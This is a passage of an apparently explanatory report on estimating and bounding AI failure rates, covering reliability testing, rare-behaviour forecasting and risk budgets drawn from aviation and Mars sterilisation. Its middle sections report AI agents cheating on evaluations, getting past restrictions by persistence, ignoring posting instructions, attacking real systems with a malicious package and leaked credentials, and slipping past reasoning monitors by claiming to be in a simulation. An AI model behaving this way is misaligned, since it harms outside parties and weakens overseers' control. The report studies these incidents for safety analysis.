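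Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a short task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Smooth curves like Ord's and Hamilton's miss this flat stretch, where a 99% horizon might lie.

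Results on test suites may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ too much for this to test METR's measurements directly, but an operator who took a failure rate from the chart could be far too optimistic.

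### Catching errors along the way

The constant-hazard model assumes that one failed subtask ruins the whole task, but this need not happen if something catches the mistake in time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that used a small, fairly cheap language model to make more than a million moves in a row without an error.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models that tried to write out the whole solution went wrong after a few hundred moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues instead used several fresh copies of the model for each move, and each copy saw only the general strategy, the previous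 move and the current position. The system kept asking for answers until one led every other by a set number of votes.

Suppose that a copy answers correctly with probability p, that the copies err independently and that there is only one wrong answer to choose. With a required lead of k votes (a different k from the Weibull shape), the chance that the vote picks the right move is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

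If a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, it is practically certain to make a mistake within a million moves without voting. Requiring the winning answer on each move to lead by two votes lowers the chance of any mistake to 65%, and requiring a lead of three lowers it to 0.1%. Each extra vote makes an error on any one move about a thousand times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

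Their result shows that a model that makes errors at a given rate per step can still complete a very long task if voting removes enough of them. The errors that survive the vote still compound, and the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^n applies if p is the rate of those surviving errors. The experiment shows that this rate can be far lower than the model's own error rate. A single run of a million moves without a mistake suggests that it is at most a few in a million, which is hundreds of times lower than 1 in 1,000.

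The voting method worked under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the copies only had to carry it out. Each move had one correct answer, and the copies could vote on it before the system made the move. A vote would come too late to prevent a mistake if an agent had already sent an email or deleted a database.

The errors also have to be largely independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, some moves were much harder than average, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independence would predict. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors. Voting makes errors more likely if the correct answer is not the most likely one. If each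 copy is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three picks the correct one only 23% of the time.

### Harm in long runs

Harmful conduct can raise a model's score in tests of task success. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so a longer horizon could have reflected more skill or more cheating.

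Long runs give an agent more chances to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods and tried out internally. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post results only on the company's internal Slack, but after an hour of attempts it posted them publicly on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions.

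Such persistence matters even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each independent attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after five attempts will get past it about 5% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts will get past it about 87% of the time.

In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence. If no single action counts as a failure, a union bound over single actions gives a risk of zero, however harmful the sequence is. For this kind of harm, the bound has to cover whole episodes.

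OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell from its account how common this kind of failure is, only that it happens.

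### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has published counts from a 2026 review of cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its products.

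Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. In July, it reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, it found that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

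The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs of the same test.
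- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It studied the first three incidents in depth and attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

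The actions in one of these runs were far from independent. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, but it settled on its plan by about the seventieth and spent most of the rest carrying it out. To test how hard the model was to stop, Anthropic replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

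OpenAI likewise found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. The evidence comes from few runs, but it suggests that models can become more likely to behave harmfully as a task goes on, even where they become less likely to fail the task.

### Rates that depend on the setting

Any failure rate calculated from Anthropic's counts depends heavily on which transcripts are included. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 1 in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million, or roughly 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other settings.

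Anthropic also built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems. In this simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

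Failure rates of 1 in 69 million and four in five can both be correct, because an average over all runs combines the failure rate within a dangerous setting with how often that setting occurs. Suppose one run in a million takes place in such a setting, and a model causes severe harm in 80% of those runs and in no others. Its average rate is 8 in 10 million. If a fleet of 1,000 copies does one run each and the operator treats the runs as independent, the operator would calculate a 0.08% chance of any harm. But if a faulty update puts the whole fleet in the dangerous setting at once, the operator should expect about 800 harmful runs. The setting is then a common cause, a shared flaw or trigger that makes many copies fail together. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company are a small real example.

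Voting among copies would not help in this setting, since most copies of Mythos 5 would vote for the harmful course. A better model helps, but the risk still accumulates over repeated runs. If a model causes severe harm in 30% of runs in the dangerous setting and the runs are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs causes severe harm. Making the dangerous setting rarer can help more. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

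Small changes within the setting also change the failure rate. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic added hints that its target was real, but it never uploaded the package by the original route when one line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own in the actual incident but continued the attack in most replays.

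These figures therefore don't measure a general rate of harm for Claude, let alone for AI agents. The transcripts come from several models and from a mix of training and testing that differs from customer use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards are in place. The count also includes only what the scans could find. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

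Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of being both simulated and real. Its earlier tests therefore could not show how often the models would cause harm in that situation, no matter how many runs they included.

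## Can testing show that a failure rate is low enough for a lifetime?

Even if a developer's tests cover the situations a system will meet in use, and the system passes every test, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the developer can claim. Showing that the rate is low enough for a large fleet usually takes more tests than a developer can run, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about failures without waiting for them to happen.

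### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. When np is 3, this chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests will turn up a failure. It is not the probability that this system is safe.

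The fleet in the running example takes 3.65 billion actions a year, and its operator needs a failure rate of at most 2.7 × 10^-12 per action to hold the year's risk to 1%. Under the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low takes about 1.1 × 10^12 actions without a failure, or 300 years of the fleet's use. Even showing the developer's original bound of one in a billion takes 3 billion actions without a failure, or 300 days. If the test for the lower rate turns up a single failure, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and the test takes about 470 years instead of 300.

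To show that the lifetime failure probability is at most 1%, a tester needs about 300 lifetimes without a failure, regardless of the size of the fleet and whether a lifetime is a thousand actions or a trillion. One lifetime without a failure shows very little. After a year without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit is still an average of three failures a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next year would be 95%.

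A developer can save time by testing more copies at once. With 300,000 copies in simulated environments, the test would take a year, and at a tenth of a cent per action it would cost about $1.1 billion. A checker would also have to judge whether each of the trillion actions was harmful. If the checker catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the test gives no information about how often that kind occurs.

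### From a clean record to the next year

An operator may prefer to know the chance that the next year will also be clean. Calculating this requires a prior, which states how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The simplest prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance of n clean trials is the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean trials is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials are clean, given that the first n were:

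(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After one clean year, the fleet has a 50% chance of a second. It needs 99 clean years for a 99% chance that the next year is clean. This is fewer than the 300 years given by the rule of three because the formula averages over all the failure rates consistent with the record, while the rule of three uses a rate near the top of that range.

When m = 1, the formula gives a hazard of 1/(n + 2) at the next trial. That hazard falls only about as fast as 1/t, so its sum is infinite and failure is eventually certain. This result comes from the prior, which assigns zero probability to a system that never fails.

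A different prior can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a developer gives a 1% chance that the system is perfect and spreads the other 99% evenly over all failure rates. After a million clean trials, the developer should be 99.99% sure that the system is perfect. That confidence is hard to justify, because the even spread puts almost no weight on failure rates near one in a billion, and hidden flaws that rare matter most over a long deployment. When failure rates are too low to test, the conclusion depends mainly on the prior.

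### Ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

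In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but cost rarely allows more than ten copies. These times are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Showing the required rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

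Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that later fixes would keep cutting the rate in the same proportion. Even so, the program would reach the required rate only after 23 fixes, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

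Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. This is probably because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

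A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The same problem arises when a developer retrains an AI model after a failure. Retraining can change behaviour far beyond the failure that prompted it, so the old model's time without failures is weak evidence that the new model is reliable.

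Fast computers have made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that this shifts the doubt to whether the test set-up and the method for judging the results can be trusted. They still thought that some requirements were too strict for anyone to demonstrate before a system was in use. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is practical. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

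Long tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Such predictions are harder for AI, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

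A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close a model came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request once but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

The first step is to estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. Another, which needs less compute, is to calculate the model's probability of giving one specific harmful answer.

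Jones and colleagues then look at the highest of these probabilities, which tend to rise as the number of queries grows. To describe this growth, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to forecast the score that only one query in a million, for example, would exceed.

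A straight line on this plot means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-16, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10^-8. The exponent has halved, and the forecast assumes it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, which gives 10^-4 for 10,000 queries, 10^-2 for 100,000 and about 30% (10^-0.5) for 10 million.

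A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The same line predicts the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful, which is the lifetime failure probability when each step is one query.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

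Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were accurate to within a factor of ten. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only this higher figure.

The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 20).

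Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, which is only a stand-in for the chance of getting useful instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecasts.

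In a year, the fleet takes more than 7,000 times as many actions as there were queries in the largest deployment in these tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested it at that scale. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model.

Forecasts with errors this large are better for warning that a failure rate is too high than for showing that it is below a very strict limit. If the forecast for a fleet were 2.7 × 10^-12 per action and the true rate were 20 times that, the yearly risk would be 18% instead of 1%.

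### When the forecasts are too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. One source of error pushes the forecast up for every model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line tends to climb too fast.

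Other errors depend on the model. A straight line overshoots the true scores if they level off as queries get rarer, and falls short if they rise ever faster. The forecast can also be far too low if the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query, because a line fitted to the scores of ordinary queries doesn't account for it. If one query in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries will contain about ten.

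Real prompts can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

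Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in longer replies and found no leaks, but they trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

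### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

A model may also give a harmful answer to an ordinary query only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

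Sampling 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled from this version, which gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the original model's failure probability.

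Angell and colleagues' method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers without a failure would show only that the probability is below 0.6%.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a rewording that was not designed to trick the model. A low probability for one query is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for similar queries.

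Some estimates are extremely low, and one, 5 × 10^-12, is close to what the fleet needs. But Angell and colleagues could check their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, too few to confirm a rate that low. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies, not on agents that take many actions.

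Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They measure how often blends comply with a harmful request, starting where compliance is common, and extrapolate to the original model. On one small model, this method identified which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples. The extrapolation relies on the logarithm of the compliance rate changing linearly with the blend. Pernice and Aranguri observed this pattern, but it may not hold elsewhere.

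A thirtyfold saving would cut the fleet's 300 years of testing to ten, but nobody has shown that the method works at such low rates and for whole sequences of actions.

### Certifying a task with several milestones

Some dangerous tasks require an agent to succeed at several stages in a row, such as setting up its own server and then acquiring money. Testers can start the agent from a prepared state at each stage and see whether it gets through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) showed that if the agent fails every test at every stage, what this proves depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

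They took a published test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task.

Suppose first that the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone. The chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the record is compatible with any p up to that value. At 8.8%, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. Unequal chances that are equally compatible with the record give a smaller product, so equal chances are the worst case for an unbroken run.

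If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row to finish. In B attempts, such a run can start at B − 3 points. By the union bound, the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 6/100,000, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation gives a limit of 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. At 8.8% per attempt, its chance of finishing is below 1% after 10 attempts, above 1% after 11, and more than 99.9% after 169. The same test record can therefore be consistent with a risk of at most 1% or with the agent being almost certain to finish, depending on whether it can save its work.

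The amount of testing needed differs even more for longer deployments. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test attempts if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does. Agents that keep files and notes between attempts may be closer to the second case.

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test, whatever has happened before. The test cannot check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if it reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared. The calculation also assumes that the agent has no other route to its goal.

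A shared cause can make the independence assumption false even if every measured success rate is accurate. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in 5% of deployments and every attempt fail in the rest. Tests from fresh starts would correctly find a 5% success rate at each milestone. If the attempts were independent, the chance of passing both milestones in two attempts would be 0.25%. Here it is 5%, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

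## How is a total risk budget set for a fleet and shared among its copies?

Tests can show, at best, that a failure rate is below some level. Whether that level is low enough depends on how much risk people will accept from the whole fleet. A lifetime risk budget is a cap on the lifetime failure probability that an operator or regulator sets in advance and treats as a quantity to use up. Risk allocation means dividing this budget among steps, periods or copies.

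Dividing a risk budget equally is easy. If the 1,000 copies in the running example share a budget of 1% for the year, each gets one in 100,000, and by the union bound the total risk stays within 1% however the copies influence one another. Choosing the total and working out how much of it each action uses are much harder. Engineers and scientists in other fields have tried to do both.

### One in a billion per flight hour

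Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours began as a share of a larger total. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, traces it to a standard British authorities applied to Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems, so they concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

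Checking this total directly would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the British authorities found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions (ways for its systems to fail) that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The authorities assumed there were 100 failure conditions, but nobody had counted them. If an aircraft has 300 and each is exactly at its limit, the total risk is three times what the authorities intended.

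The limit also doesn't depend on how many hours a fleet will fly. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft had about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe from a single failure condition over 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, that fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average. The FAA calls a failure condition "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. That definition becomes stricter as airlines buy more aircraft, but the limit stays at one in a billion per hour. The FAA warns in its circular that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

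Aviation rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one copy of an AI model makes a fatal error once in a million actions and a second copy checks its work, the two copies' failures would count as one under this rule, because both copies have the same weights and may well miss the same error. The developer therefore could not multiply the two probabilities and claim a rate of one in a trillion.

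### One in a thousand for Mars

In the 1960s, scientists planning the first landings on Mars feared that microbes from Earth would spread there before anyone had looked for native life. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of completing 1,200 successful experiments before that happened. This left a total risk budget of one in 1,000 for contaminating the planet before the experiments were complete.

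*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of a NASA meeting in December 1965, sets out how they divided it. Half went to landers and half to flybys and orbiters, which might crash by accident. Sagan and Coleman expected 30 flybys and orbiters, so the limit for each was

0.0005 / 30, or about 1.7 × 10^-5.

The landers' half took more steps. Each would carry about 20 experiments, of which Sagan and Coleman expected only 9% to succeed, so 1,200 successes would take about 670 landings. They gave a microbe that reached the surface a 1% chance of surviving and spreading. The average number of living microbes that each lander could release was therefore

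0.0005 / (670 × 0.01), or about 7.5 × 10^-5.

Sagan and Coleman's published limits were two to three times higher. According to the critique, most of the difference arose because they used the wrong kind of logarithm.

COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, adopted similar limits in 1964. A lander was to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), a study group in Florence calculated the lander limit from each attending member's best estimate of every quantity in the formula. In 1969, COSPAR capped the total risk at one in 1,000 per planet for the whole "period of biological exploration", and each spacefaring nation received a fraction of it.

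The limit for each mission depended heavily on how many missions people expected. The critique pointed out that 670 successful landings, which would take about 740 launches if nine in ten succeeded, were too many to expect in roughly a decade. That figure also clashed with the estimate of 30 flybys and orbiters, because every lander needs a craft to carry it to Mars, and that craft could crash too. With 30 landers, the same budget would have allowed each one a chance of about one in 600 of carrying a microbe, about 17 times looser than COSPAR's limit.

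The formula also required an estimate of the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, there was little scientific basis for any figure, and estimates between 1964 and 1978 differed by a factor of as much as ten billion. The lower the estimate, the more microbes a spacecraft could carry within the same risk budget. A mission planner could therefore justify almost any amount of sterilisation, or none, without changing the agreed total of one in 1,000. COSPAR gave up this approach in 1984 and now sets requirements mainly by destination and type of mission.

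### One in 10,000 per falling satellite

Satellites each have a risk limit, but there is no limit on the total risk from a fleet of them. US government guidelines on orbital debris allow a spacecraft that re-enters the atmosphere up to a one in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. This is a small risk for an agency that brings down a few spacecraft a year.

A company with 10,000 satellites that replaces each one every five years brings down 2,000 a year. If every satellite were at the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one casualty would be 18% in a year and 63% over five years. To keep the five-year risk to 1%, the company would have to limit each satellite's risk to one in a million. A real constellation may be far safer, because satellites that burn up completely pose almost no risk to people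 on the ground, but the limit per satellite does not require a safer constellation.

### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued that AI companies should also state how much risk is too much. One of their examples is a rule that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They left X and Y open. They encouraged companies to start experimenting with such limits, but thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to set them.

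Koessler and colleagues also explain why a risk limit means little until someone defines its scope. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. The period a limit covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year. But a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with an AI system's help, and a 12-month limit would leave that harm out.

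Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set numerical risk limits, use them to choose the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds for decisions, because capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. A numerical limit also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate of the risk, but setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable.

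At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that these thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identify the right danger but give an inspector nothing to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives marks to companies that state their risk tolerance in numbers, ideally as the probability of a specified amount of harm. One provider scored zero because it had stated no risk tolerance at all.

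Many organisations now judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers choose different baselines, which affects how much total risk they can add. Suppose a company accepts each new model if it raises the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon by no more than 0.01 percentage points. If the company compares each model with a world that already contains the previous ones, it can release 100 models that each meet this limit but together add a full percentage point. It would notice the accumulation only if it kept comparing new models with the world before the first release.

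The table shows what each limit applies to and whether it caps a total.

| Limit | What it applies to | Does it cap a total? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: 10^-9 | One failure condition, per flight hour | No, the risk grows with hours flown |
| UK nuclear power: risk of death "unacceptable" above 10^-4 | A member of the public, per plant-year | Only for one plant in one year |
| Mars, 1969: 10^-3 | One planet, for the whole period of exploration | Yes, across all nations |
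| US rocket launches: 10^-4 | One launch, three hazards together | Only for one launch |
| US re-entry guideline: 10^-4 | One spacecraft | No |
| Koessler and colleagues: Y percentage points | The added risk from one AI system | Only with a fixed baseline |
| AI companies' capability thresholds | One model | No, they usually contain no probability |
| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations in training | One model | No, it measures computing power |

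Capability thresholds and the EU's limit on computing power do not depend on how many copies of a model run or for how long, so a company could multiply its fleet by a hundred without crossing either. But the extra copies would count toward a limit on added risk, because more copies can do more harm.

### When copies fail together

Copies that share a risk budget may fail independently or from a common cause. If each copy's probability of failure is fixed, a common cause doesn't change the expected number of failures, only how likely the copies are to fail together.

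Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of failing during a year. The table compares three possible sources of that risk. In the middle row, half of each copy's risk comes from a shared flaw that would make every copy fail.

| Source of each copy's risk | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 63% | practically zero |
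| Half independent, half shared | 1 | 39% | 0.05% |
| A shared flaw | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

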